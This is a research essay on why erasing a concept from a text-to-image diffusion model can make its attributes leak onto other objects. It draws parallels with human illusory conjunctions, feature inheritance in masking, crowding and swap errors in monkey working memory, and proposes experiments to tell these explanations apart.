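Since the weights stayed the same, poorly aligned attention must have caused a good share of the errors. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) explains that such errors arise because attention mixes information softly across the whole image and has no mechanism to reserve a feature for one object.

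Rassin and colleagues also describe attributes that leak onto things the prompt never mentioned. For example, the prompt "a spiky bowl and a green cat" produced a spiky plant. Saha and colleagues' verifiers checked for the attribute only on the two named objects, so they would have missed wood that leaked onto the ground or a nearby tree. The true amount of leakage after an edit could therefore be higher than measured.

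### What has changed in newer models

Many newer models use a text encoder that reads in both directions, which seems to help them follow prompts. *DiT-Air* (2025) compares a left-to-right CLIP with a bidirectional one. The two classified and retrieved images about equally well, but image models that used the bidirectional version followed their prompts better.

FLUX relies mainly on T5, whose tokens also attend to words on both sides. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) kept the embedding of one token, replaced all the others with padding, and generated an image to see what that token contained. For "a green dog", the image from "dog" alone showed no green. Across 15,950 pairs of words or phrases from the same prompt, one item's embedding brought the other into the image only 11% of the time. Such leakage can still cause errors. They collected 110 prompts in which a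 neighbouring word gave an ambiguous one the wrong meaning, such as "bats fly around a baseball stadium", and reduced the errors in one version of FLUX from 94% to 14% by substituting an embedding computed without the misleading context.

If "bench" in FLUX contains little of "wooden", erasing "bench" should resemble the case with no shared component, and the adjective should survive almost whole. The comparison is loose, though. FLUX updates its text embeddings from block to block as they exchange information with the image, so no single matrix corresponds to W in the toy edit.

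Cleaner text embeddings haven't stopped models from misassigning attributes. *TexTailor* (2026) reports that Qwen Image, a recent model, fails on "A blue cloud and a white sky", and that Stable Diffusion 3.5 sometimes confuses colours and objects. The cloud prompt reverses the usual colours, which suggests that the failure comes from the objects' typical colours rather than from leakage between words.

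In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced this cause inside FLUX. They replaced some of its sublayers with close approximations made of interpretable units, then calculated how much each unit raises or lowers the activity of later ones. One unit responds to red regions on any object. For "a white stop sign", the words "stop sign" raise that unit's activity and "white" lowers it, but the sign often still comes out red. On eight such prompts, the unedited model drew the requested colour in 36% of images. Suppressing the red unit raised this to 56%. Suppressing three associated units as well raised it to 82%, but destroyed the object in 14% of images. When the prompt asked for a blue strawberry, the strawberry disappeared every time, presumably because red is so central to recognizing one.

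A noun carries default attributes, and erasing it should remove those along with the object. An edit to "bench" may well delete the wood that the model would have drawn by default. But if the user asked for a "wooden bench", the wood stays because "wooden" has a separate token.

Mazur and colleagues also came close to separating an object from its material. With the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", they suppressed five units that respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove", and the bat became a plain wooden stick. Over a wider set of prompts, this kind of intervention kept the object's shape but removed its identity in 87.5% of images. Suppressing the units for the object's name instead made the object disappear or turn into something else in 46% of images. The model can evidently keep an object's appearance after losing its identity. In the baseball example, the wood stayed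 where the bat had been, without attaching to another object.

Timing matters in these models as it did in the older ones. FLUX draws a picture in as few as four steps. For the units they traced, Mazur and colleagues found that the text accounted for 90% of the influence at the first step and 5% at the last. Suppressing the units for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing them during the last two never removed it. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), which studies diffusion models turned into image classifiers, also finds the worst misbinding at early, noisy steps. If an edited model applies the bench's "wooden" to the bird, it probably does so while the picture is still mostly noise.

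### What the mechanism predicts

An edit that separates a noun more cleanly from its adjective leaves more of the adjective to attach elsewhere. In the toy edit, the ratio (n·w)/(n·n) measures that separation. At a ratio of 0 the edit leaves "wooden" unchanged, while at 0.4 it moves the word a good part of the way towards the anchor. Researchers could calculate the ratio for every attribute and object in Saha and colleagues' test set from the text encoder alone. Among prompts where UCE removed the object, those with the lowest ratios should show the most leakage.

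In UCE's published figures, colour leakage rose by 30 points after the edit and material leakage by only 10. This would fit the idea that attributes leak because the edit leaves their adjectives intact, if red, green and blue are less closely associated with particular objects than wood, rubber and metal are. That is plausible but hasn't been measured. The comparison between methods seems to count against the idea, because UCE does the least damage to other concepts and also leaks least. But the six methods differ in much more than how they treat adjectives, so a fair test would compare prompts within one method.

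The preserve set P allows a more direct experiment. Suppose an engineer erases "wooden bench" and adds "wooden" to P, the obvious way to protect the adjective. In the toy edit this protects it completely, since ΔW = r·(1, 0) moves n by the full displacement and leaves w unchanged. If the mechanism is right, the edited model should again be able to draw a wooden chair, and it should also draw more wooden birds when prompted for a wooden bench and a bird.

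## Colours and shapes that change places in brief displays

In the toy attention step, removing "bench" lets "wooden" dominate the place where the bench would have been, but this doesn't explain how a bird elsewhere in the picture becomes wooden. People who see a display too briefly make this kind of error, attributing one object's properties to another. Psychologists have studied for decades which conditions make these errors more common.

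### Reporting shapes after digits

Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt published the best-known experiments in 1982, in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (reprinted in 2012). People seldom notice seeing a green rose or grey leaves, but Treisman and Schmidt expected such errors when people had no time to focus on each object in turn. They called these errors illusory conjunctions, in which people register features correctly but combine those of different objects.

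In their method, as Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019) describe it in *The eye that binds*, people's main task was to report two digits at the sides of a brief display. They then reported features of the letters, digits or shapes in between. Reporting the two outer digits forced them to spread their attention across the display.

*Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes Treisman and Schmidt's fourth experiment. People saw four shapes, each a circle or a triangle, filled or hollow, large or small, and each in a different colour. A cue then marked where one of the shapes had been, and people described that shape. Treisman and Schmidt counted a conjunction error when people gave it a feature from another shape, and a feature error when they gave it a feature that had not appeared at all. The rate of feature errors showed how often people guessed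 or misperceived. Conjunction errors were more common than feature errors, but the excess disappeared in a further experiment without the digit task.

The number of conjunction errors expected from guessing depends on the number of possible answers. With two letters and four colours, as in Henderson and McClelland's experiments, someone who guesses will name the correct colour a quarter of the time, the other letter's colour a quarter of the time, and an absent colour half the time. Guessing therefore produces half as many conjunction errors as colour errors, and only the conjunction errors beyond that number count as illusory conjunctions.

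*Neural Correlates of Visual Feature Binding* (Ro, Pierce and colleagues, 2025) describes a task designed to cause many binding errors. Eighteen people saw a coloured triangle and a coloured diamond for 150 milliseconds, and had to compare two letters beside the shapes before choosing the triangle's colour and orientation from six options. They were right on 35% of trials. On 23% they chose the correct orientation with the diamond's colour. The other four wrong answers made up the remaining 42%, an average of about 10% each.

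Some of that 23% must be guesses. Ro and colleagues estimated how many using a model with separate probabilities for registering the orientation, registering each colour, and correctly joining the triangle's colour to its orientation. They estimated the last probability at 0.58, where 1 means perfect binding and 0.5 means chance. By this estimate, people who had registered the features still joined them wrongly about 42% of the time.

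SEE, the benchmark that the wooden bird example comes from, does not count feature errors. After the prompt "a red bench and a bird", the verifiers check for a red bird but not for a blue or green one. Some birds are red anyway, and an edit that made the bird's colour erratic would produce more birds of every colour. To show that the bench's colour had leaked, the excess of red birds over blue and green ones would have to be larger in the edited model than in the unedited one.

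### Attention as glue

Treisman and Schmidt were testing feature integration theory, which *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) set out in full. According to the theory, the visual system registers colours, orientations and other simple features automatically across the whole scene. It identifies objects later, by attending to one location at a time and joining the features it finds there. Without that attention, features are "free floating" and can combine at random, though observers' knowledge makes them unlikely to see some combinations, such as a blue sun in a yellow sky.

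Much of the early evidence came from visual search. Treisman and Gelade asked six people to find a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, which required them to use both colour and shape. Each extra letter added roughly 60 milliseconds to the search, as if people were checking the letters one by one. When the target was any blue letter or any S, people could identify it by a single feature, and each extra letter added about 3 milliseconds.

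Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, point out that when Treisman and Schmidt removed the digit task, they changed not only attention but also how long the display lasted, how soon people reported the shapes, and how certain people were of the location. Some of the errors might have arisen in memory while people were reporting the digits.

Henderson and McClelland changed the order of report to test whether memory causes illusory conjunctions. When people always reported the letter before the digits, the errors disappeared, but people may also have paid less attention to the digits. In a later experiment, a cue after the display told them which to report first. Reporting the letter first reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

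These errors are also hard to produce. Several of Henderson and McClelland's first attempts failed, and they succeeded only after closely copying a 1989 experiment by Asher Cohen and Richard Ivry. Cohen and Ivry had found illusory conjunctions mainly when both letters lay between the digits, inside the region people were attending to, which fits feature integration theory well. But when Henderson and McClelland analysed their own data by position, the location of the letter that supplied the wrong colour hardly mattered. Errors were common when the letter that received the wrong colour lay just inside a digit, on the side nearer the centre of gaze. They propose that attending to a digit casts a "shadow" over a letter there, so the letter is poorly processed and open to colours from elsewhere.

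This suggests that leakage may depend on the condition of the object that receives the attribute. A bird that an edit has weakened may become wooden more readily than an intact one. Across Saha and colleagues' six erasure methods, leakage was highest where the edit did the most damage to concepts it should have preserved. A comparison within one method would be more convincing. The preserved objects that the edit damages most should pick up the most attributes, as long as the model still draws them.

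### Uncertainty about where features lie

Ashby, Prinzmetal and colleagues offer the main alternative in *A formal theory of feature binding in object perception* (1996). In their location-uncertainty theory, people perceive the locations of features with some error and join features that seem to be in the same place. These errors can therefore produce illusory conjunctions without any failure of attention.

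A simplified version shows how this works. Put two objects a distance d apart on a line, and suppose that the observer registers the position of each feature with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. One object's shape takes whichever colour seems closer to it. It takes the wrong one if exactly one of two things happens: the two colours seem to have changed order, or the shape seems to lie beyond the midpoint between them. These events are independent, with probabilities

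a = Φ(−d / (σ√2)) and b = Φ(−d / (σ√6))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The probability of a wrong match is therefore a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), which falls with distance as follows:

| Distance between the objects | Wrong colour |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1σ | 42% |
| 2σ | 25% |
| 3σ | 12% |
| 4σ | 5% |

Ro and colleagues' estimate of 42% corresponds to a distance of about one σ. Their shapes were one degree of visual angle wide and one degree apart, so position errors of roughly the width of a shape would be enough to explain the result.

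The best evidence for the theory comes from objects close together. Henderson and McClelland cite many experiments in which illusory conjunctions became rarer as the distance between objects grew. In a 1995 experiment by William Prinzmetal and others, people confused the colours of neighbouring letters whether the display lasted 150 milliseconds or 15 seconds, and whether or not they had a second task. Feature integration theory has trouble explaining this, because 15 seconds is plenty of time to attend to each letter.

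The theory explains errors between distant objects less well. Treisman and Schmidt found no effect of distance among items shown between the digits, and Cohen and Ivry found only a small one. Some illusory conjunctions combine features from opposite sides of the visual field. Henderson and McClelland conclude that researchers have been studying two kinds of error under one name. They attribute errors between close neighbours largely to crowding, which is the difficulty of recognizing something in peripheral vision when other things are near it. They attribute errors between distant objects to attention.

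Experiments on eye movements can test both theories, because eye movements involve shifts of attention and distort where people see things. Reuther and colleagues preregistered the methods and analyses of their first experiment. They showed ten people pairs of letters drawn from B, P, Q and R for 20 milliseconds before, during or after an eye movement, and asked whether an R was present and whether it was black or white. A P and a Q together contain the strokes of an R, but a P and a B do not, so comparing false reports of an R for these two pairs helps to separate recombined strokes from ordinary mistakes.

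If eye movements made locations uncertain, binding errors should have increased around the movement. If attention reached the landing point before the eyes did, errors there should have decreased. Illusory conjunctions became slightly more common only for letters that appeared during the movement and close to central vision. After a second experiment on that condition, Reuther and colleagues concluded that eye movements do not disrupt binding.

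The result weakens the case for location uncertainty less than it seems to. In the simplified model, features are matched only by their relative positions, so moving them all by the same amount changes nothing. An eye movement might shift a letter and its colour together in this way. In an image model, shifting the whole layout should likewise do no harm, but a mismatch between the attention maps for "wooden" and "bench" could.

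### Similar colours and similar shapes

Ivry and Prinzmetal (1991), in *Effect of feature similarity on illusory conjunctions*, tested whether people exchange similar features more often than dissimilar ones. Twelve students saw two coloured letters between two digits for about 90 milliseconds. They reported whether the digits matched, then the colour and identity of the target letter. The colours were red, orange, green and blue. Two pairs were similar (red with orange, and green with blue), and the other four were dissimilar.

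The students gave the target the other letter's colour more often when the two colours were similar. Simple misperception could explain this, since people sometimes mistake green for blue even when nothing blue is present. Ivry and Prinzmetal therefore ran two more experiments in which people identified the features almost perfectly, and the effect of similarity remained. They also found that people exchanged similar letters more often than dissimilar ones.

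This seems to conflict with the fourth experiment in Treisman and Schmidt's earlier study, where people exchanged colours equally often between items with the same shape, size and filling and between items that differed in all three. Ivry and Prinzmetal suggest that the results differ because similarity may matter only within the dimension that changes places. On this account, people easily exchange two similar reds, but they are no more likely to exchange the colours of two items when both are triangles.

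That distinction rests partly on one null result, and pilot tests by Ro and colleagues point the other way. Participants made far fewer illusory conjunctions with more distinctive shapes than with the triangle and diamond, which share some features. But the distinctive shapes also reduced other errors, so they may simply have made the task easier.

### A patient who lost locations and kept features

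The patient R.M. had strokes that damaged both parietal lobes. He had Balint's syndrome, in which people can usually see only one object at a time and have great difficulty locating it. UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together* (1995) announced a study of R.M. by Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman. He could identify individual letters and colours, but when he looked at two letters in different colours, he often saw a letter in the wrong colour.

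R.M. made these errors even when he could look at the display freely. According to the study's abstract on SciSpace, he also couldn't judge where things were, either in absolute terms or relative to each other. The abstract attributes both problems to an inadequate representation of space. *A world unglued*, a review of research on patients who can see only one object at a time, describes a related test in which R.M. had to read a coloured word and ignore a white one. He did poorly on this test, which required him to match the colour to the word in the same place.

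His case supports the assumption, shared by both theories, that people use location to join features. It doesn't show which theory is right, because damage to his spatial representation could equally have disrupted attention to locations or made the represented locations less precise.

R.M. is the closest human parallel to binding damage in an edited model. If an edit impairs binding by impairing the model's ability to locate objects, the model should also get worse at prompts such as "a cup to the left of a plate", which contain no attributes to misassign. SEE's prompts never specify where the objects should be, so they don't test this. If an edited model still placed the cup correctly but put the bench's wood on a bird, the error would need another explanation, such as a left-over attribute.

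### Features that go astray together

In crowding experiments, binding doesn't fail equally for every feature. In one experiment in *Pooling of continuous features provides a unifying account of crowding* (Keshvari and Rosenholtz, 2016), people judged the crossbar of a small T-like figure placed between similar figures. The results suggested that the bar's position and tilt stayed together even when people mistakenly reported those of a neighbour. In another, people judged the colour, orientation and stripe width of a striped patch. These features were only imperfectly bound, so people could misreport one without misreporting the others.

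Features can also differ in the type of error they cause. Yashar and Carrasco (2024), in *When periphery rules*, reanalysed an experiment in which people reported such features on continuous scales, which reveals more than a choice between a few options. Their models of misreporting treat people's answers as a mixture:

P(answer) = (1 − γ − β)·(spread around the target) + γ·(random guesses) + β·(spread around the neighbours)

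Here γ is the guessing rate and β is the rate at which people report a neighbour's feature. A competing model assumes a single distribution of reports, centred on a weighted average of the target and its neighbours. The misreporting model described orientation and tilt better, and people mostly took these features from the neighbour farther from the centre of gaze. The averaging model described stripe width better. People also reported neighbours' colours, with only a slight preference for the outer neighbour. An image model has no centre of gaze, so the preference for the outer neighbour doesn't give a prediction for erasure, but the difference between exchanging and averaging features does.

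Keshvari and Rosenholtz doubt that crowding involves separate features losing their places. In their model, peripheral vision summarizes each region with a rich set of statistics about its contrasts, orientations and colours. They generated new images that matched these statistics but were otherwise random, and asked people to identify letters in them without a time limit. People made many of the same errors as observers of the original crowded displays. For example, the new images sometimes seemed to contain an "I" that was not in the original. Cross-attention also averages information, but over the words of a prompt rather than a region of the image. An image model could therefore produce something like an illusory conjunction without any process that detaches "wooden" and moves it to the bird.

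### What the theories predict for an edited model

Both theories predict more leakage when the model locates objects or attributes less precisely. This prediction has the most support so far, since Rassin and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both reduced misassigned attributes by aligning the attention maps for adjectives with those for their nouns. But this changed how well the maps matched, which isn't quite the same as how precisely the model located anything, and neither study varied precision in steps to see whether leakage changed with it.

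The effect of distance would be more informative, because the theories disagree about it. Location uncertainty predicts that wood will reach nearby birds more often than distant ones. Feature integration theory in its simplest form predicts no effect of distance among equally unattended objects. The cross-attention formula has no term for the distance between two places in an image, so leakage through the embedding of "bird" might not depend on distance. A steep decline in leakage with distance would suggest that wood spreads within the image, through layers that exchange information between locations.

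Saha and colleagues report leakage by type of attribute but not by distance, though their images may allow a test of whether distance matters. All the models started from the same random seeds, so the bench's position in the unedited model's picture can be used to estimate where the edited model would have put it. Researchers could measure how far that position is from the bird in the edited picture and check whether nearer birds are more often wooden. The estimate would be poor if the edit changed the layout.

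The human results predict different effects of similarity depending on what moves. If "wooden" moves from the bench to another object, Treisman and Schmidt's null result suggests that a chair should be no more likely to receive it than a bird. If the other object moves into the place meant for something wooden, Ivry and Prinzmetal's experiment with letters is more relevant, and it suggests that a chair should appear there more often than a bird. The two blue chairs that Saha and colleagues obtained after erasing "vehicle" suggest that objects may sometimes move. Concept overlap also predicts an effect of similarity, so finding that chairs become wooden more often than birds wouldn't by itself show which explanation was correct.

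SEE has partly tested whether some attributes leak more than others, and colour leakage generally rose the most after editing. Crowding research suggests also examining the form of the errors. Given "a large couch and a small donut", an edited model might draw a large donut, which would be an exchange, or a medium one, which would be an average. A yes-or-no question about whether the donut is large cannot record a medium donut as a separate outcome. Measuring the donut's size, or a colour's exact hue, would let researchers fit Yashar and Carrasco's models to the images.

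A prompt with two attributes would show whether they leak together. With SPM, "large" appeared on the preserved object in about 73% of images for size prompts, and colours did in about 50% for colour prompts. If the two leaked independently at those rates in "a large red bench and a bird", both would reach the bird in about 37% of images. A much higher figure would suggest that the model transfers the bench's attributes together, although images that are bad in every respect could also raise it.

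All these predictions come from displays in which every object is still present. When Ro and colleagues' participants gave the triangle the diamond's colour, the diamond was also in the display. They were asked only about the triangle, so their answers couldn't show whether the colours had changed places or one had spread to both shapes. After a successful erasure, the object that "wooden" described is gone from the picture, so the model can't be confusing two visible objects. The human results therefore apply more directly to the unedited model's errors and to failed erasures, such as the couch that stayed large while the donut beside it grew. For a bench that has disappeared, a closer comparison is an object that a mask hides from awareness while some of its properties remain visible.

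## An invisible line whose offset appears on its neighbours

In the closest human parallel to erasure, vision scientists hide a line from viewers' awareness, but the viewers still see a detail of its shape on the lines around it.

### Masking an object without covering it

In metacontrast masking, a later display hides an earlier one without overlapping it. *Grouping based feature attribution in metacontrast masking* (Otto, 2008) describes the standard case. A vertical line flashes on a screen, followed by a pair of lines, one on each side of where it was. People see only the pair if it comes about 50 milliseconds after the first line, but they see the first line clearly if the pair comes at the same moment or more than 150 milliseconds later. The first line is therefore bright enough and lasts long enough to be seen, and it disappears because of the pair.

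Some properties of a hidden target can appear in the mask that hides it. In 1935 Heinz Werner showed people a polygon and then a ring around it, and the ring seemed to have teeth. Otto also cites reports of masks that took on the target's brightness or seemed to last longer because of the target.

In *Seeing properties of an invisible object*, Herzog and Koch (2001) flashed a vernier, a vertical line whose lower half sits slightly to the left or right of its upper half, and immediately replaced it with a grating of parallel lines. People didn't see the vernier, but the grating seemed to have its offset. The vernier's tilt or motion could also reappear in the grating. Herzog and Koch call this feature inheritance. The inherited property is weaker than the original. According to Hamker (2008), in *The mechanisms of feature inheritance as predicted by a systems-level model*, the grating looks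 much less tilted than the hidden line was.

When the grating had more lines, the vernier became visible, and people saw two objects with separate features. The grating therefore inherited the vernier's offset only when people couldn't see the vernier as a separate object. Edited image models don't always follow this pattern. Saha and colleagues' models often enlarged the donut even though the large couch was still in the picture.

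### An offset that moves with the neighbouring lines

Otto, Oğmen and Herzog (2006), in *The flight path of the phoenix*, used a longer sequence, called sequential metacontrast. Herzog, Otto and Ögmen (2012), in *The fate of visible features of invisible elements*, give the timings. A central line appears for 20 milliseconds. After a 30-millisecond blank, a pair of lines appears, one on each side of where the central line was. Three more pairs follow, each farther out. People see two lines moving outward from the centre but don't see the central line.

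To check that the central line was invisible, the researchers showed the sequence once with the line and once without, and asked which version contained it. People did little better than chance. This test is demanding because in many masking experiments, as Herzog, Hermens and Öğmen (2014) point out in *Invisibility and interpretation*, people can't identify the target's features but can still tell that a target was there.

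The researchers then offset the central line and kept all the others straight. People attended to one of the two moving lines, or streams, and reported whether it was offset to the left or right. *A New Conceptualization of Human Visual Sensory-Memory* (Öğmen and Herzog, 2016) reports that their answers matched the hidden offset on about 80% of trials. If people guessed whenever they saw no offset, they saw the hidden one on about 60% of trials.

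Next, the researchers gave a later line an offset in the opposite direction. Agreement with the hidden offset fell to about 50% when this line was in the attended stream, but hardly changed when it was in the other stream. Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, found the same pattern in 18 people, who were right on 70% of trials with one offset and 47% with two opposite ones.

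Choices between left and right can't show whether opposite offsets cancel each other, because people would split their answers the same way if they saw a straight line and guessed, or if they saw the line offset to the left on half the trials and to the right on the others. For years, researchers thought the offsets did cancel. Herzog and colleagues supported this view by subtracting 50 points from the agreement score to measure each offset's influence. They found that the influence of two offsets shown together was close to the sum of their separate influences.

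Holdsworth, Menétrey and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for winner-take-all dynamics in long-lasting visual integration*, had people report the direction and size of the offset with a mouse. When there were two opposite offsets, people reported either direction about equally often, with an offset about as large as when there was only one. They didn't report straight lines more often, so opposite offsets compete until one wins. Two offsets in the same direction added up, making the line look more offset than one did.

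A similar rule in an image model would affect prompts that give both objects an attribute. With the bench removed, "a wooden bench and a rubber bird" should produce birds that are entirely wooden or entirely rubber. With the couch removed, "a large couch and a large donut" should produce a bigger donut than "a couch and a large donut" does. Colours may behave differently. Herzog, Hermens and Öğmen describe displays in which a green disk replaces a red one and people see a single disk in a blended colour, yellow.

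### Two offsets in the same place

Nearness might explain these results, since the hidden line appears right next to the first pair. Otto describes the experiment that rules this out as the main cause. After the central line, one line appears on each side of it, and both then move to the left. In the third frame, the right-hand line is exactly where the central line was. The researchers gave an opposite offset to one of the two lines in that frame, and asked people to attend to one of the streams:

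| Attended stream | Second offset on the left line | Second offset on the right line, in the hidden line's place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Combines with the hidden offset | Doesn't combine |
| Right | Has only a slight effect | Combines with the hidden offset |

Both rows used the same displays. Two offsets in the same place had no effect on each other when people attended to the left stream, while offsets in different places combined. Whether offsets combined depended on whether both belonged to the attended stream. Otto interprets the slight effect in the bottom row as a small leakage between streams. The combining result is hard to explain with the location-uncertainty theory, which predicts that features in the same place are the easiest to mix up.

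An extra line can change where the hidden offset appears by changing how the hidden line is grouped, without altering the hidden line itself. In another version that Herzog and colleagues describe, people attended to the right stream. When the researchers added a straight line to the right of the central line in the first frame, the right stream began with the added line and the left stream began with the central one. The hidden offset no longer influenced reports about the right stream, and the second offset determined them instead. When the extra line was on the left, the central line remained part of the right stream and the two offsets combined.

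Attention seems to determine which stream people report, but not how the features combine. Herzog and colleagues describe an experiment in which a tone indicated which stream to report. The tone came between half a second before the sequence began and half a second after, so in some trials people learned which stream to report only when the display was over. The offsets still combined within each stream. This differs from feature integration theory, in which attention joins features, but that theory mainly concerns different kinds of feature, such as colour and shape, and here both features were offsets.

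Features combine only if people see one continuing object. Öğmen and Herzog (2021), in *Information Integration and Information Storage in Retinotopic and Non-Retinotopic Sensory Memory*, say that when researchers broke a stream in two by removing some lines, people could report the two offsets separately. When something covered the same lines instead, the offsets combined as before. Chen and Yeh (2013), in *Perceived Object Continuity and Spontaneous Retrieval of Features from an Inhibited Object*, found a similar rule for colour and orientation, which are closer to the attributes in a prompt. The features of an object that people had just suppressed affected their responses to the next object, but only if people could see the two as the same object.

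### Systematic attribution and how it might work

Otto concludes that the visual system isn't making a mistake. Offsets combine within a stream and barely affect the stream next to it. Researchers usually attribute illusory conjunctions to a shortage of attention, and a rapid series of lines might also overload the visual system, but overload alone wouldn't explain this pattern.

A moving object stimulates each part of the retina only briefly, so no single location receives enough information to analyse it. Each part also keeps responding for a while afterwards, so the object would leave a blurred trail without some correction. Herzog and colleagues propose that the process addresses both problems, because the brain suppresses the traces but passes their features on to the moving object. For example, a red car driving at night passes through lamplight and shadow, so an average along its path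 gives a better idea of its colour than any one moment does.

This explanation also weakens the comparison with erasure. The visual system treats the hidden line and the moving line as one object at different times, so it assigns the offset to that object. A bench and a bird are two objects, so the better counterpart of the moving line is whatever the model draws in the bench's place. When "a blue couch and a potted plant" produced two blue plants, one of them may have replaced the couch and taken its colour in this way. But a bird elsewhere in the picture should show no wood beyond a small leakage like the one between streams.

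Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Otto leaves it open but suggests recurrent processing, in which later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. Hamker tested this idea with a computer model originally built to simulate attention. The model received a tilted bar for 30 milliseconds and then a grating for 300. Feedback changed the response of each orientation unit i by

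feedbackᵢ = Iᵢ × [A − max(r)]⁺ × w × eᵢ

Here Iᵢ is the input from the image and eᵢ is the signal sent back from the later stage, which still reflects the bar. r is the activity of all the units, A is a ceiling, w is the strength of the feedback, and the plus sign means negative values count as zero. Because the terms multiply, feedback can strengthen only a response that the image already supports. A slightly tilted bar therefore pulls the grating's apparent tilt towards its own, while a bar with a very different tilt has little effect.

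Feedback alone was enough to produce inheritance in the simulation. This counts in the model's favour, since Hamker didn't design it to produce inheritance. But the model can't group lines into objects, so it can't explain why the stream matters. Hamker also describes a rival account by Zhaoping, which relies on connections within the first visual area of the cortex. Herzog and colleagues propose that the brain sets up a separate representation for each moving group and sends features to it. Their account explains the role of streams but specifies less about the neural circuits.

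Menétrey and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp to see when each step happens. They could detect each offset in the recordings about 200 milliseconds after it appeared, even when people couldn't perceive the two offsets separately. A different pattern, about half a second after the sequence began, distinguished correct from incorrect reports. The brain evidently registers a hidden feature soon after it appears and only later settles what the person will report, although the later pattern could reflect the choice of which button to press.

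Each denoising step also starts from the output of the last, so a trace of wood in the early noise could persist even if the prompt no longer reinforced it. Researchers could test this by deleting "wooden" from the prompt after the first few steps. If the edited model still drew as many wooden birds, the developing image must have preserved the trace.

### Which object should become wooden?

The human experiments predict that a left-over attribute will go to the object that the model groups with the erased one. In an image model, the grouping could come from syntax, if the prompt links the two nouns; from position, if one object takes the other's place or stands next to it; or from meaning, as with a bench and a chair.

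This prediction would help to distinguish a left-over attribute from damage to binding. People's ability to bind features is intact in these displays, yet they misplace the offset in an orderly way. If the bench's wood followed the grouping in the prompt, the model would probably still be binding attributes by its usual rules, but with a noun missing. Damage to those rules should scatter the wood more evenly.

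SEE's prompts can't test this, because each names only one preserved object. The test needs two, with a change in grouping that leaves the objects themselves the same, like the extra line in the first frame. Four prompts would be enough:

| Prompt | Wood follows the grouping | Wood goes to the next noun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wooden bench with a bird on it, and a cup | Bird | Bird |
| A wooden bench with a cup on it, and a bird | Cup | Cup |
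| A wooden bench and a cup, with a bird on the bench | Bird | Cup |
| A wooden bench and a bird, with a cup on the bench | Cup | Bird |

For each object in each prompt, researchers would measure how much more often it is wooden after the edit than before. They would then subtract the other object's increase from the grouped object's increase and average the differences over the four prompts. Each object is the grouped one twice, once in each position, so averaging cancels any general tendency for cups to become wooden or for the material to transfer to the nearest noun. A result near zero would count against the grouping prediction. If the same object showed the larger increase in all four prompts, the reason might be its similarity to a bench, which researchers could test by replacing the cup with a chair.

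The prompts don't separate syntax from position, since a bird on the bench is also close to where the bench would be. "A wooden bench with a bird far behind it" would keep the syntactic link between bird and bench but move the bird away. Only images that contain both preserved objects should count.

A null result would mean little if the unedited model did not use the grouping, so researchers should first check that it puts the named object on the bench. The experiments on people have a similar complication. *Features integrate along a motion trajectory* reports that features combine when the moving object stays intact, and *Investigating the relationship between subjective perception and unconscious feature integration* notes that in one experiment by Drissi-Daoudi, Öğmen and Herzog (2021), whether people combined features seemed linked to whether they saw an intact object.

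Unlike most erasure, masking hides an object only briefly and changes no connections in the brain. It can therefore show what happens to a left-over attribute, but not what happens when an edit damages binding. Inference-time methods such as Semantic Surgery are the closest match to masking because they leave the model's weights unchanged. Running the four prompts on both Semantic Surgery and a fine-tuning method such as ESD would help test whether changing the weights affects binding. If the wood followed the grouping under Semantic Surgery but scattered under ESD, the weight changes would be the likely reason.

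## Monkeys that report the wrong remembered colour

Even if researchers knew which object becomes wooden, they would not know which stage of the model failed. The text encoder might link "wooden" to the wrong noun, or it might link the words correctly and the denoising network might then make the wrong object wooden. Both failures would produce the same picture. Memory researchers face the same difficulty with swap errors, in which someone reports a feature that belonged to another remembered item. People who saw a red square and a blue circle sometimes say that the square was blue. They may have stored a blue square, or stored both shapes correctly and then retrieved the wrong one.

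In *The neural basis of swap errors in working memory*, Alleman, Panichello and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these failures apart by analysing brain recordings from two macaques.

### The task and the swap rates

On each trial, a monkey saw two coloured squares, one above the other, for half a second. After a delay of up to a second, a symbol indicated which square to report. After another delay, the monkey looked at the matching colour on a colour wheel. The wheel's rotation changed on every trial, so the monkey couldn't plan its eye movement in advance. In another version of the task, the cue came before the squares, so the monkey could ignore the irrelevant one from the start.

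An answer close to the other square's colour might be a swap or a random guess that was close by chance. Alleman and colleagues estimated the rate of each with a mixture model like the one Yashar and Carrasco used for crowding. In this model, correct answers cluster around the target's colour, swaps cluster around the other colour, and guesses spread evenly around the colour wheel. The table gives the 95% intervals for each monkey.

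| Monkey and task | Correct | Guess | Swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E, cue after the squares | 60–72% | 16–27% | 8–19% |
| W, cue after the squares | 76–82% | 12–18% | 4–8% |
| E, cue before the squares | 65–78% | 9–18% | 10–22% |
| W, cue before the squares | 73–85% | 3–13% | 9–19% |

Swaps were no rarer when the cue came first, although the monkey then needed to remember only one colour.

### What the brain activity should look like after each error

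The electrodes picked up 80 to 181 units per session, each a single neuron or a small group, in areas from visual to prefrontal cortex. Alleman and colleagues modelled the activity during the first delay as a sum of two parts, one for each square:

r(u, l) = W_u·f(u) + W_l·f(l) + noise

Here u and l are the upper and lower colours, f turns a colour into a short list of numbers, and the matrices W_u and W_l convert those numbers into activity. Because the matrices differ, green above blue produces a different pattern from blue above green. A monkey that stored the colours in the wrong places should show r(l, u).

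After the cue, the model also represents which square the cue indicated and which colour is the target. Suppose that green was above blue and the cue indicated the upper square. A monkey that answered "blue" could have made any of three errors:

| Error | Pattern expected |
| --- | --- |
| Misbinding in storage | Blue above green, already in the first delay |
| Selecting the wrong item | Cue for the upper square, but blue as the target |
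| Misreading the cue | Cue for the lower square, and blue as the target |

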